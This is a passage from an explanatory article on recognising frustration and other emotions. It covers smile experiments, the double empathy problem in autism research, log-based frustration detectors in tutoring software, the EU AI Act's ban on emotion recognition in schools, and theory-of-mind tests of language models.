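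In the second, 27 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought they were testing a web form. It showed error messages about the format of the date, then about the length of their "About Me" text. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, and a message falsely stated that 94.5 per cent of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. Finally, the form showed nearly unreadable CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, and rejected every answer. The students then had to explain to the camera why they had been so slow. Afterwards, they watched a video of a laughing baby and described a funny experience of their own.

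Nearly 90 per cent of the employees did not smile when they acted out frustration, whereas nearly 90 per cent of the students smiled when they explained their failure, although they reported being frustrated. Suppose that delight and frustration are equally likely and that 95 per cent of delighted people smile (an invented figure). If only 10 per cent of frustrated people smile, as in the acted clips, then by Bayes' rule a smiling person has a 90 per cent probability of being delighted. If 90 per cent of them smile, as the students did, the probability is only 51 per cent, so a smile is almost useless for telling delight from frustration.

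Programs trained to sort the clips into frustration, delight and neutral were also less accurate on the students' clips. Using both face and voice, five of them averaged 82 per cent correct on the acted clips and 42 per cent on the students' clips, where always choosing the most common category would have scored 38 per cent.

The two groups also differed in ways besides acting. The employees were remembering an old frustration, while the students had just had a new one. The students also came from a single university. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students may have smiled to cope with a setback or to be polite. They could still have smiled out of politeness while alone in the room. The researchers cite an earlier finding that people watching a pleasant video smiled as much when they believed friends were watching it elsewhere as when the friends were beside them.

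To compare people with machines, Hoque and colleagues took 34 clips of smiles from the recordings of students filling in the form or watching the baby. Ten people watched the clips without sound and recognised 84 per cent of the delighted smiles but only 54 per cent of the frustrated ones. The second figure is about what guessing would give, since tossing a coin for each clip would identify about half of the frustrated smiles. The researchers instead call it below chance, because 59 per cent of the clips showed frustration.

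On one clip of a frustrated student, only one of the ten judges chose frustration, and the other nine all gave the same wrong answer. The judges split evenly on one of the delighted smiles.

The best classifier scored 92 per cent and recognised every frustrated smile. It measured the strength of each smile second by second, so it could use changes over time. Delighted smiles were usually stronger and lasted longer, 13.8 seconds on average against 7.5 for frustrated smiles.

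This comparison may overstate the classifier's accuracy. All the delighted smiles came from people watching one video and all the frustrated ones from people filling in one form, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell watching from typing. The researchers also padded the shorter clips with zeros, so it could have used a clip's length as a clue. They tested it on each clip after training it on the other 33, which could include the same student's other smile. Hoque and colleagues warn that this kind of testing can give optimistic results, and later detectors often did worse on new groups of people.

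The students also smiled differently from one another. Some smiled much more strongly when delighted, and some began their complaint with a broad smile that soon disappeared. At least one smiled much the same way in both situations. Averaging the smiles hid these differences. An observer who knew how each student usually smiled could probably have judged some of them more accurately than one who applied a general rule.

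### How much a face can show

Researchers have long disagreed about how closely faces match feelings. An influential tradition holds that people everywhere recognise the expressions of six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), which do not include frustration. To be useful to an observer, an expression has to be reliable, meaning that people usually make it when they have the feeling. It also has to be specific, meaning that they rarely make it otherwise, and the students' smiles were not specific to delight.

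*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tested this with photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Observers' ratings of a face also changed when they read its scenario, so two observers told different things about a situation may disagree about the same face. These faces were also posed, so the study can't show how often people make them in daily life.

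*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* offers an explanation for some of this variation. Some emotions, such as envy and regret, seem to have no distinctive facial expression, and whether people display an emotion depends on how much showing it would help or harm them. A student might hide frustration to seem good-humoured, or show it to get help.

Faces may still carry useful information that a single emotion label leaves out. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe a theory in which particular appraisals of an event produce particular facial movements. Observers first infer the appraisals, then combine them into a judgement of the emotion. If this is right, a frown could help an observer infer how someone has appraised an event, even when the observer can't tell anger from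 frustration. The observer would still need other evidence to identify the event.

### Autistic and non-autistic observers

People who show feelings differently may also find each other harder to read. Researchers long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a lack of empathy. In 2012, the British sociologist Damian Milton proposed instead that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. He called this mutual difficulty the double empathy problem, an idea that TPGA's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026) credits with wide influence on autism research. If Milton is right, autistic people should understand each other better than non-autistic people understand them.

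Some evidence suggests that the two groups express emotions differently. SciTechDaily's *Autistic Faces Show Emotion Differently And That's Not a Deficit* (2026) reports a University of Birmingham study of 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults, who produced nearly 5,000 expressions of anger, happiness and sadness. To show anger, the autistic participants relied more on their mouths and less on their eyebrows. Their happy smiles were subtler and did not reach the eyes. However, participants made these expressions on request, and the smile experiments give good reason to doubt that people make the same faces spontaneously.

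In *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, Rum, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect understanding. Five autistic and five non-autistic adults told emotional stories from their own lives on video and rated how they had felt. Then 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic participants each watched one video from each group. They continuously rated how positive or negative the storyteller felt, and also rated 12 specific emotions, including anger but not frustration. The researchers treated the storyteller's own ratings as correct.

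Autistic and non-autistic participants were about equally accurate. Relative to non-autistic participants, autistic participants did slightly better with autistic storytellers, by 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 6 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.059), so the result only weakly supports Milton's prediction.

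The differences between storytellers were much larger. For the continuous ratings, an accuracy near 1 means that a participant's ratings rose and fell with the storyteller's, and a negative score means that they tended to move in opposite directions:

| Group | Average accuracy for each storyteller |
|---|---|
| Autistic storytellers | 0.78, 0.70, 0.04, −0.04, −0.49 |
| Non-autistic storytellers | 0.63, 0.52, 0.48, 0.43, 0.04 |

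The easiest and hardest storytellers to read were both autistic. The averages were about 0.20 for autistic storytellers and 0.42 for the others, but with only five people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

Rum and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in accuracy came from each source. Differences between storytellers produced a variance of 0.167 and differences between participants only 0.004, with 0.051 left over. About three-quarters of the variation therefore came from how readable the storytellers were, and less than 2 per cent from how skilled the participants were. People of similar skill can still give different ratings, but both groups misread the hardest storyteller in the same direction, much as the nine judges did with the frustrated smile.

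This pattern did not hold for the 12 specific emotions, where storytellers and participants each accounted for about an eighth of the variation and three-quarters remained unexplained. Each storyteller seems to have told only one story, so the researchers could not tell whether the person was hard to read or the story was hard to follow.

Non-autistic participants rated their own empathy higher, by 0.67 standard deviations in the abstract and 0.48 in the supplementary tables, but they were no better at identifying the storytellers' feelings. Steigman (2026) writes in *When We Misread Autistic People* that people who reported more empathy were not necessarily more accurate. An observer's certainty that someone is frustrated may therefore be weak evidence that the person is.

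Autistic participants more often said they worked through their answers carefully. In separate experiments with 1,239 adults, *Intact but Protracted Facial and Prosodic Emotion Recognition Among Autistic Adults* found that autistic people recognised emotions from faces, eyes and speech as accurately as others, but took longer. As in the maze, people can reach similar answers by thinking in different ways.

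Other tests of the double empathy problem have had mixed results. In an experiment described in *The social self*, autistic people passed information to each other as well as non-autistic people did, and mixed pairs did worse. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) found in *Do you feel me?* that people in the general population had more trouble following autistic narrators' emotions than other people's. This supports the claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people, but not that autistic observers do better. In *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026), 106 adults tried to infer people's thoughts from videos of conversations, and the autistic participants did not have the advantage the researchers expected.

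Researchers also dispute the idea itself. *The double empathy problem* (2024) argues that it has been poorly defined and confused with other concepts, while *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* (2025) calls it an urgently needed alternative to mainstream autism research. The results from Rum and colleagues suggest that group membership alone would be a poor guide for a machine, because the five autistic storytellers differed so much. The autistic participants were also volunteers, who may not represent autistic people who need more support.

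### One person in different settings

The psychologist Geoffrey Bird argues that theory of mind depends on knowing how people differ. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, summarise a talk in which he proposed representing minds along continuous scales instead of in separate categories. He emphasised how a person's traits carry over from one context to another, and urged researchers to abandon tests that don't measure understanding well.

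Suppose a friend of the chess player has noticed that she goes quiet when she loses. If she also goes quiet when a colleague ignores her advice, the friend can use what he learned at the chessboard to understand her at work. Her reactions don't need to be typical for this to work. Someone who always laughs when frustrated may mislead strangers but be easy for her friends to read. But if the chess player goes quiet over chess and argues at work, her friend needs to know how she reacts in each setting.

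The experiments with observers provide very little evidence about this. The game agent's designers programmed it to follow the same rules in every match. Hoque and colleagues recorded each student in two moods but in a single session, and Rum and colleagues could not compare the same storyteller across several stories. The Birmingham researchers recorded people's expressions while they spoke and while they matched their faces to sounds, but neither situation resembles a frustrating day.

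*The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* found no difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in how consistent their own emotional experiences were, after allowing for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's feelings. This doesn't show that either group was very consistent, and people who experience an emotion consistently may not express it consistently.

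A better test would follow the same people through several kinds of setback and ask them each time how they felt and why. Observers could then judge some episodes knowing how the person had reacted before, and others without knowing. If that knowledge helped only when the setting stayed the same, a machine would have to learn a person's reactions separately for each setting. A long history of smiles might not help with the student who smiled in much the same way whether frustrated or delighted, and it would be more useful to know that the form had just rejected another answer.

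## Detecting frustration in pupils who use learning software

Learning software records much of the context that facial expressions don't show. A mathematics tutoring program logs every answer a pupil enters, every hint she opens and every pause in between, so it can detect when she gets the same fraction wrong for the fourth time. Researchers have used sensors, and later these logs, to detect frustration while pupils work. A program that could do this reliably might help frustrated pupils before they give up, without interrupting the others.

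### A puzzle with two buttons

In *Automatic prediction of frustration*, Kapoor, Burleson and Picard (2007) tested a sensor-based system on 24 pupils aged 12 and 13. The pupils tried to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move a stack of six discs from one pole to another, one disc at a time. It takes at least 63 moves, and some correct moves feel like steps backwards. The screen showed an animated character that watched the pupils, and two buttons labelled "I'm frustrated" and "I need some help". Ten pupils clicked the first button, five clicked the second and nine clicked neither.

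The system had to predict which pupils would click "I'm frustrated", and the researchers counted pupils who asked for help as not frustrated. A camera tracked each pupil's head and face, sensors in the chair recorded posture, the mouse measured how hard the pupil pressed it, and electrodes on the hand measured skin conductance, which tends to rise when someone is more alert or excited. The researchers reduced these readings to 14 numbers, each averaged over 150 seconds. They trained the system on 23 pupils, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until it had made a prediction for all 24.

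The system was right about 19 of the 24 pupils, or 79 per cent. It identified eight of the ten who clicked "I'm frustrated" and wrongly labelled three of the other 14 as frustrated. Always predicting "not frustrated" would have been right about 14 pupils, giving a chance rate of 58 per cent, so using the sensors led to five more correct predictions. Someone guessing with a 58 per cent chance of being right each time would get 19 or more correct about 3 per cent of the time. But the researchers tried several window lengths and kept the one that worked best, which makes a lucky result more likely than that.

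The timing of the recordings is a bigger problem. Pupils who clicked "I'm frustrated" did so after about 174 seconds on average, and the system used the 150 seconds before the click. For the other pupils, it used the period from 225 to 375 seconds. It may have learned partly to distinguish the first minutes of a puzzle from later ones. Kapoor and colleagues also raise the possibility that the system was detecting a type of pupil instead of a mood, because no pupil provided examples both with and without frustration.

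The button lets pupils report their own feelings, so nobody has to interpret their faces. But some frustrated pupils may not have wanted to admit it, and others may have asked for help because they were frustrated. The system gave one girl who clicked "I need some help" a 77 per cent probability of frustration. The researchers counted this as a mistake, but it may have been correct.

Both buttons made the character apologise for not knowing more about the puzzle and remind the pupil that the mind gets stronger with exercise, like a muscle. This might encourage a pupil who is losing heart, but it would not help one who has misunderstood the rules. The system also recorded every move and whether it was legal. This could have helped tell these two kinds of pupil apart, but the researchers did not use the moves in their predictions.

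### How a log becomes a detector

Later researchers built detectors from logs alone. Schools can use these much more easily, since the software keeps a log anyway and nobody has to wire up the chairs. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, used this approach with urban, suburban and rural pupils who were working with a mathematics tutor. (Ryan Baker, one of the researchers, is not the Baker of the food-truck study.)

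Observers in the classroom watch one pupil at a time for a short interval and note whether she seems frustrated, bored, confused or absorbed in her work. To build a detector from these notes, researchers find the same interval in the software's log and calculate features from it, such as the number of wrong answers, the number of hints and the length of the longest pause. They train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to predict the observers' labels from these features. They then test it on pupils whose data was not used in training, because it could otherwise score well by recognising the habits of particular pupils.

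The labels are the ground truth, so the detector learns to predict what an observer would write down. *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2010) describes how observers produced such labels in schools in the Philippines. They worked in pairs, stood diagonally in front of or behind a pupil, and watched her for 20 seconds from the corner of their eye so that she would not notice. Their guide listed signs of each state, including banging on the keyboard, hair-pulling, deep sighs and remarks such as "What's going on?!" for frustration, and head-scratching or questions such as "Why didn't it work?" for confusion.

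To measure how well two observers agree, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers agree on 80 per cent of intervals and would agree on 45 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.35 / 0.55, or about 0.64. The observers in the Philippines reached 0.63 for pupils' feelings. They had practised together and discussed their disagreements until they agreed, so the score reflects how similarly they applied the guide, which could still be wrong about a particular pupil. It would miss a pupil who sits still while frustrated, or one who smiles when frustrated, as most of the students with the faulty web form did. Baker and colleagues note that the Filipino pupils showed their feelings openly and that observers elsewhere might need a different list of signs.

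Kappa can also measure how well a detector agrees with the observers, and it is more informative than the percentage of correct answers. If pupils are frustrated in 5 per cent of intervals, a detector that never reports frustration is right 95 per cent of the time, but its kappa is zero. Another common measure is AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen interval with frustration than to a randomly chosen one without. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

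### Urban, suburban and rural pupils

Ocumpaugh and colleagues trained detectors on one group of pupils (urban, suburban or rural) and tested them on the other two, then trained detectors on all three groups together. The combined detectors worked better across the three groups than those trained on a single group, but they still did not work well for every group. The detectors generalised better across urban and suburban pupils than to rural ones. All the pupils used the same tutoring software, so identical software is not enough to make a detector transfer between groups.

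An invented example shows how transfer can fail. Suppose that pupils are frustrated in 5 per cent of intervals at two schools. At the first, pupils open three hints in a row in 60 per cent of the frustrated intervals and 10 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, a pupil there who opens three hints has a 24 per cent probability of being frustrated:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

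At the second school, the teacher tells everyone to read all the hints before starting a problem, so pupils open three in a row as often when they are content as when they are frustrated. Opening three hints is therefore not evidence of frustration there, and the probability that a pupil who does so is frustrated stays at 5 per cent. A detector trained at the first school would still put it at 24 per cent. Adding pupils from the second school to the training data would reduce this error, but the detector would then give less weight to opening three hints at the first school, where it is good evidence of frustration.

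Several things besides where pupils live could produce the same result. Pupils in different places may express frustration differently, which would also change the observers' labels. Teachers may also use the tutor differently. If most of the rural pupils came from a few schools, the detectors may have failed because of something about those schools that has little to do with rural life.

A much larger study was more encouraging. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained a detector on data from 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform over a whole school year. They grouped the students by how they typically used the platform and by demographic features, and found that detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others. Detectors trained separately for each group had only a small advantage over a general one.

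The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. They compared different kinds of groups, and a year of data from tens of thousands of students gives a detector more chance to learn clues that work for nearly everyone. A detector can also perform "similarly well" across groups while being mediocre in all of them, so a school would need to know whether the scores were high enough to act on. For now, a school that buys a detector has good reason to test it on its own pupils first, especially if the training data came from only a few schools.

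### Boredom seems to do more harm

Even an accurate detector may be looking for the wrong feeling. Designers of learning software have often assumed that they should reduce frustration, but Baker and colleagues found that boredom was more of a problem. They compared three groups who used different kinds of software:

- In the United States, 28 undergraduates spent 32 minutes with AutoTutor, which teaches computer literacy through typed conversation. They then watched a video of themselves and labelled their own feelings every 20 seconds.
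- In the Philippines, observers watched 36 high-school students play *The Incredible Machine* for ten minutes. In this game, players build contraptions to do things like light a candle.
- Observers also watched 140 younger Filipino students use Aplusix, an algebra tutor, for 45 minutes.

Averaged over all the students, engaged concentration took up 60 per cent of the time, confusion 13 per cent, and frustration and boredom between 4 and 6 per cent each. But the undergraduates who labelled their own states reported frustration about as often as concentration, while in the two studies with observers, concentration was far more common. The software, the students' ages and the country also differed, so the comparison can't show whether observers missed some of the frustration.

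The researchers then asked how likely a feeling was to still be there at the next observation. They used a measure built like kappa:

*L* = (P(same state next | state now) − P(state)) / (1 − P(state))

A value of zero means that a student who is bored now is no more likely than usual to be bored next time, and a value of one means that she is certain to be.

| Software | Boredom | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
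| AutoTutor | 0.130 | 0.059 |
| *The Incredible Machine* | 0.261 | 0.120 |
| Aplusix | 0.212 | 0.071 |

Suppose that Aplusix students are bored 5 per cent of the time and frustrated 5 per cent of the time. These numbers would then give a bored student about a 25 per cent chance of being bored at the next observation, three minutes later, and a frustrated student about a 12 per cent chance of still being frustrated. Boredom lasted longer than frustration in all three groups, which makes the pattern fairly convincing. But the researchers tested each value against zero, not boredom against frustration, and few students were ever frustrated or bored in *The Incredible Machine*.

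Boredom was the only feeling that made students more likely to "game the system" by guessing systematically or clicking through hints to get the answer without learning anything. Earlier research had linked this behaviour to poorer learning. In Aplusix, students gamed the system more often than usual after being bored, while none of the 39 students who had been frustrated did so at the next observation. In *The Incredible Machine*, frustration made no difference, and boredom seemed to matter only for the three students who were bored more than a third of the time.

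This evidence about learning is indirect, because the researchers measured gaming rather than comparing test scores after bored and frustrated moments. They cite other studies with AutoTutor in which bored students learned less. Students could also have gamed the system unseen in the three minutes between observations. An earlier questionnaire study found that students who said they were frustrated gamed more than others. Both findings can be true if some students are more prone to frustration and to gaming, but a moment of frustration doesn't trigger the gaming.

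Frustration may matter more when people are free to stop using the software. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected 10,536 messages from 36 American undergraduates who had used OpenAI's chatbot for their own purposes between December 2022 and January 2024. A language model sorted the messages into categories, including expressions of frustration, and its labels agreed with those of human coders (kappa between 0.75 and 0.91). Students who expressed frustration, rewrote their prompts or asked for clarification were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. A child in a mathematics lesson usually can't stop using the tutor, so frustration that would make an undergraduate quit may barely show up in a classroom log.

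In the same study, apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding when a chatbot admits a mistake and fixes it. Chatbots may also apologise mostly to students who point out mistakes, and these students may have been more persistent to begin with. The language model's labels also do not show for certain whether a student felt frustrated, because the human coders had only the written messages.

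### One label, several kinds of help

Whether a frustrated pupil needs help depends on what caused the frustration. Baker and colleagues describe Helena Mentis's argument that frustration with a computer needs a remedy only when it comes from something outside the user's control, such as a bug. A bug interrupts the user's thinking, and she may keep choosing the same faulty option. Frustration with a hard problem can be a normal part of working it out, and interrupting the pupil might take away the satisfaction of solving it.

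A frustrated pupil may be finding the work too easy rather than too hard. *Towards an Understanding of Affect* applied automated detectors of feelings and knowledge to a large set of tutoring-system data, and found frustration on both very difficult and very easy material. The result depends on how accurate the detectors were, but it is plausible. A pupil who has already mastered fractions may resent having to do twenty more. If the software treats all frustration as a sign of struggling, it will give her an easier problem and frustrate her further.

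The log contains clues to some sources of frustration and none to others. These examples are invented:

| Source of frustration | What the log might contain | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is too hard | Several different wrong answers and long pauses | More time, or a smaller first step |
| The hint is unclear | The same hint opened three times, then the same mistake | A different explanation |
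| The software rejects a correct answer | The same answer entered again and again | Repairing the fault and accepting the answer |
| The material is too easy | Quick correct answers, one after another | Moving on to something new |
| She quarrelled with a friend at break | Nothing that points to the quarrel | Perhaps a word from her teacher |

The software fault is particularly easy to misread because the tutor marks the pupil's correct answer as wrong all four times she enters it, and the log records four errors she never made. A detector trained on that log may correctly detect her frustration, but a tutor that relies on the same log will classify her as needing help with fractions. It may then give her a hint on how to reach the answer she has already entered.

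A classifier with one output for frustration can't identify the source of that frustration, however accurate it is. Researchers could train it to do so, but they would need labels for each source, and a classroom observer often can't tell whether a pupil is frustrated by an unclear hint or a hard problem. It might be simpler for the tutor to offer buttons like Kapoor's, labelled "I don't understand this hint" and "I think my answer is right", so that pupils could report the source themselves. The tutor would still miss the source when pupils don't click, or when they blame the hint but have misread the question.

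### What EU law forbids

Some of these detectors are now illegal in schools in the European Union. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids anyone to put on the market, put into service for this purpose or use "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions. The article, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

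The article itself does not mention any particular kind of data. Non-binding guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 interpret the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a later post in the same series. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes facial expressions, voice, posture and, according to the law firm Freshfields, typing style, but not written text.

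On this reading, a European school could not use the 2007 system to help pupils with a puzzle, because it relied on their faces, posture and skin. A language model that infers frustration from a pupil's typed messages falls outside the ban. A detector that uses click logs probably does too, if it considers only right and wrong answers and requests for hints, since these are records of schoolwork and have little to do with the pupil's body or manner. A detector that measures a pupil's typing rhythm would probably be illegal. Pauses are harder to classify, because a two-minute gap before an answer seems close to a record of work, while tiny delays between keystrokes are part of the pupil's typing style.

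The definition of biometric data is disputed. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data is biometric only if it can identify a particular person. The Commission's guidelines do not require this for the ban, but a recital in the AI Act says the Act's definition should be read in the light of the GDPR's. If courts adopted the GDPR's narrower definition, a chair that records posture but can't tell one pupil from another might become legal.

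The medical and safety exceptions would seldom apply in schools. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and do not allow general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing fraud or protecting property. Improving a pupil's algebra is neither a medical nor a safety purpose. The ban does not cover systems that detect fatigue in pilots, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions.

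The ban covers schools and workplaces because pupils and employees have little power to refuse. The guidelines define both settings broadly, to include admissions and recruitment. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger but may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. Permitted systems of this kind count as high-risk and must meet other requirements. CMS also lists emotion detection in an online language course as permitted, but the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban extends to distance learning. Whether the ban applies may depend on whether an educational institution runs the course.

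Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers predicting a person's intentions, such as a pupil's intention to drop out. The Future of Privacy Forum finds this unclear, while Freshfields reads the guidelines as including intentions. This could matter for tutoring software that uses a pupil's face or voice to predict when she is about to give up.

The Act justifies the ban partly on the grounds that emotion recognition has limited reliability and fails to generalise. Detectors based on logs can have the same weakness, as the results for rural pupils show, but the ban probably doesn't cover them because the guidelines limit it to biometric data. A named pupil's log is still personal data, so a school that analyses one must comply with the GDPR. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority used the GDPR to order a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded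 voices, and it did so without classifying the recordings as biometric data.

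## Testing language models with stories about beliefs and feelings

A story can include events that a tutoring log does not record, such as a pupil's quarrel at break. The researchers who write the story decide what the pupil wants, what she knows and what happens to her, so they can leave out one of these facts and ask a language model to infer it. Most research on theory of mind in language models has relied on these tests, which are cheap to run and easy to score.

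### Amy applies to college

In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) used stories to test whether language models understand how a person's feelings about an event depend on their goals and beliefs. In one story, Amy, a high-school student, applies to a local state college and a private liberal arts college, and only the private college accepts her. Whether this is good or bad news for her depends on which college she wanted to attend.

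They began with a template in which an outcome and two appraisals cause an emotion. A language model then filled in the template for a particular situation and wrote two versions of each part. Amy wants either the state college or the private one. She thinks either that she can influence the decision or that admissions are mostly random. One college accepts her and the other rejects her. Combining these gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stories about the same application. The researchers chose the emotion for each story from psychological theory:

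| | She thinks she can influence the result | She thinks she can't |
|---|---|---|
| She gets what she wanted | Joyful | Grateful |
| She doesn't get what she wanted | Frustrated | Disappointed |

Each question leaves out one part of the story and asks for it:

- **Emotion.** Amy wanted the state college, thought she could influence the decision, and got a rejection. How does she feel?
- **Outcome.** Amy wanted the state college, thought she could influence the decision, and is frustrated. Which college accepted her?
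- **Goal.** The state college accepted Amy, who thought she could influence the decision, and she is joyful. Which college did she want?
- **Control.** Amy wanted the state college, got a rejection, and is disappointed. Did she think she could influence the decision?

Eight stories with four questions each give 32 questions about Amy. Gandhi and colleagues wrote ten sets like this and another ten in which the appraisals were of how safe and how expected the outcome was. They then repeated all the questions with a picture of the character's face, which brought the total to 1,280.

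The template defines frustration narrowly. The pupil in the earlier example, whose tutoring program keeps rejecting a correct answer, may well feel that nothing she does makes any difference. Under the template, she would count as disappointed, but most people would probably call her frustrated. Psychological theory predicted people's answers about these stories poorly. For emotions in the stories about safety and expectation, the theoretical labels matched people's answers only 41 per cent of the time.

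Gandhi and colleagues therefore collected answers from 567 people, about 20 for each question, and treated the most common answer as correct. To measure how far people agreed, they checked how often each person gave the answer that most of the others gave. They tested three models: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are some of the scores for the stories about goals and control, without pictures:

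| Question | Guessing | People's agreement with the majority | A model's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 25% | 64% | 62% (Claude) |
| Outcome | 50% | 92% | 87% (Claude) |
| Goal | 50% | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) |
| Control | 50% | 73% | 87% (Claude) |

The models did about as well as people, and sometimes better. They were weaker at judging whether a character felt safe, where Claude scored 61 per cent and people scored 70.

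A model can score higher than people without understanding Amy better than they do. Suppose that 14 of 20 people say she is disappointed and six say she is frustrated. The 14 agree with the majority of the others and the six don't, so people score 70 per cent. A model that answers "disappointed" scores 100 per cent, although it has given the same answer as 14 of the people.

The questions about goals include the possible answers, as the question about the florist's roses did, so a simple rule could answer them: if the character's emotion is pleasant, she wanted what happened, and if it is unpleasant, she wanted the other outcome. A program using this rule would need to know which emotion words are pleasant, but nothing about colleges or what they mean to people. GPT-4 scored only 71 per cent on these questions when it answered immediately, and 89 per cent when the researchers told it to think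 step by step. Across all questions and models, thinking step by step added about seven points.

Pictures of faces brought the models about nine points closer to the majority on emotions, but Claude's score for inferring outcomes in the stories about control fell from 87 to 73 per cent when it was also shown a face. An extra clue can evidently make an inference worse, even when researchers designed it to fit the emotion.

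### Newer models and older questions

All three models are now more than two years old. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models, some much newer, on 11,117 questions from nine existing sets. Five were decision models, which receive a list of options and return a choice and a probability for each option. The other seven were ordinary language models, which had to answer with the label of one option.

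On questions about emotions, a decision model called Jev scored highest, with 84.8 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the best of the ordinary language models, with 79.7 per cent. Across all nine sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71.6 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna 70.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65.4.

Language models have probably become better at understanding feelings since 2023, even though the ranking doesn't show it. Newer models may lose some of their advantage when they have to pick a label instead of reasoning step by step, which helped the models that read about Amy. Old public questions can also appear in training data. Whatever the reason, the ranking suggests that these question sets no longer separate strong models from weak ones very well. The ranking also depends on small scoring choices. Jev had the highest overall score but fell behind GPT-3.5 when Chung and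 colleagues left out the original tests' control questions.

Jev's stated confidence predicted its accuracy well on some sets and poorly on others. When it gave its answer a probability of at least 90 per cent, it was wrong 1.8 per cent of the time on one set and 34.9 per cent of the time on another. Software that acts on a confident answer about someone's feelings would therefore have to check how often such answers are right for that kind of question.

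### The wine in the garage

The argument about whether such scores mean anything began with false-belief stories like the one about Sally and Anne. In 2023, Michal Kosinski found that large language models could handle these stories and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied that year that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. For example, suppose Sally's basket is made of glass. She can see from the door that the marble has gone, so she has no false belief, but a model that has memorised the usual story may still answer that she will look in the basket.

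Both sides drew on a few models whose makers did not publish their training data, so nobody could check whether the models had seen the stories before. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model gives a probability to each possible next word. The researchers compared two of them:

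log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are about 1.1. A positive number is correct because David didn't see the move. In another version, he is present when Marta moves the wine, so the number should be negative. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which also varied the order of the two places and whether the last sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is there or "looks for" it there. Every passage mentioned both places twice, so a model couldn't succeed by picking the word that appeared more often.

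Fourteen of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The models were right 56.4 per cent of the time on average, slightly better than guessing. The best, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5 per cent. Models ten times as large scored about eight percentage points higher on average. The 613 adults who took the test scored 82.7 per cent, even though four-year-olds can usually do the task. Some of the adults may have lost track of the wine, which would fit Bloom and German's complaint that the test also measures memory and attention.

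These results show that exposure to text alone can make a model somewhat sensitive to what a character knows, though the models Trott and colleagues tested were less sensitive than people. The results do not settle what today's strongest models can do, because the study left out closed models and most of the models it tested were small.

They also found that wording affects judgements of what someone believes. Both people and models chose the wine's original place more often when the sentence said "thinks" than when it said "looks for". The effect in people was about as large as the average effect across the models. People who write "she thinks" often doubt that she is right, and a model can pick up this habit from text. An observer who reads that a customer "thinks the app is broken" may therefore lean towards thinking it isn't, before considering any evidence.

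### Making Sally believe it

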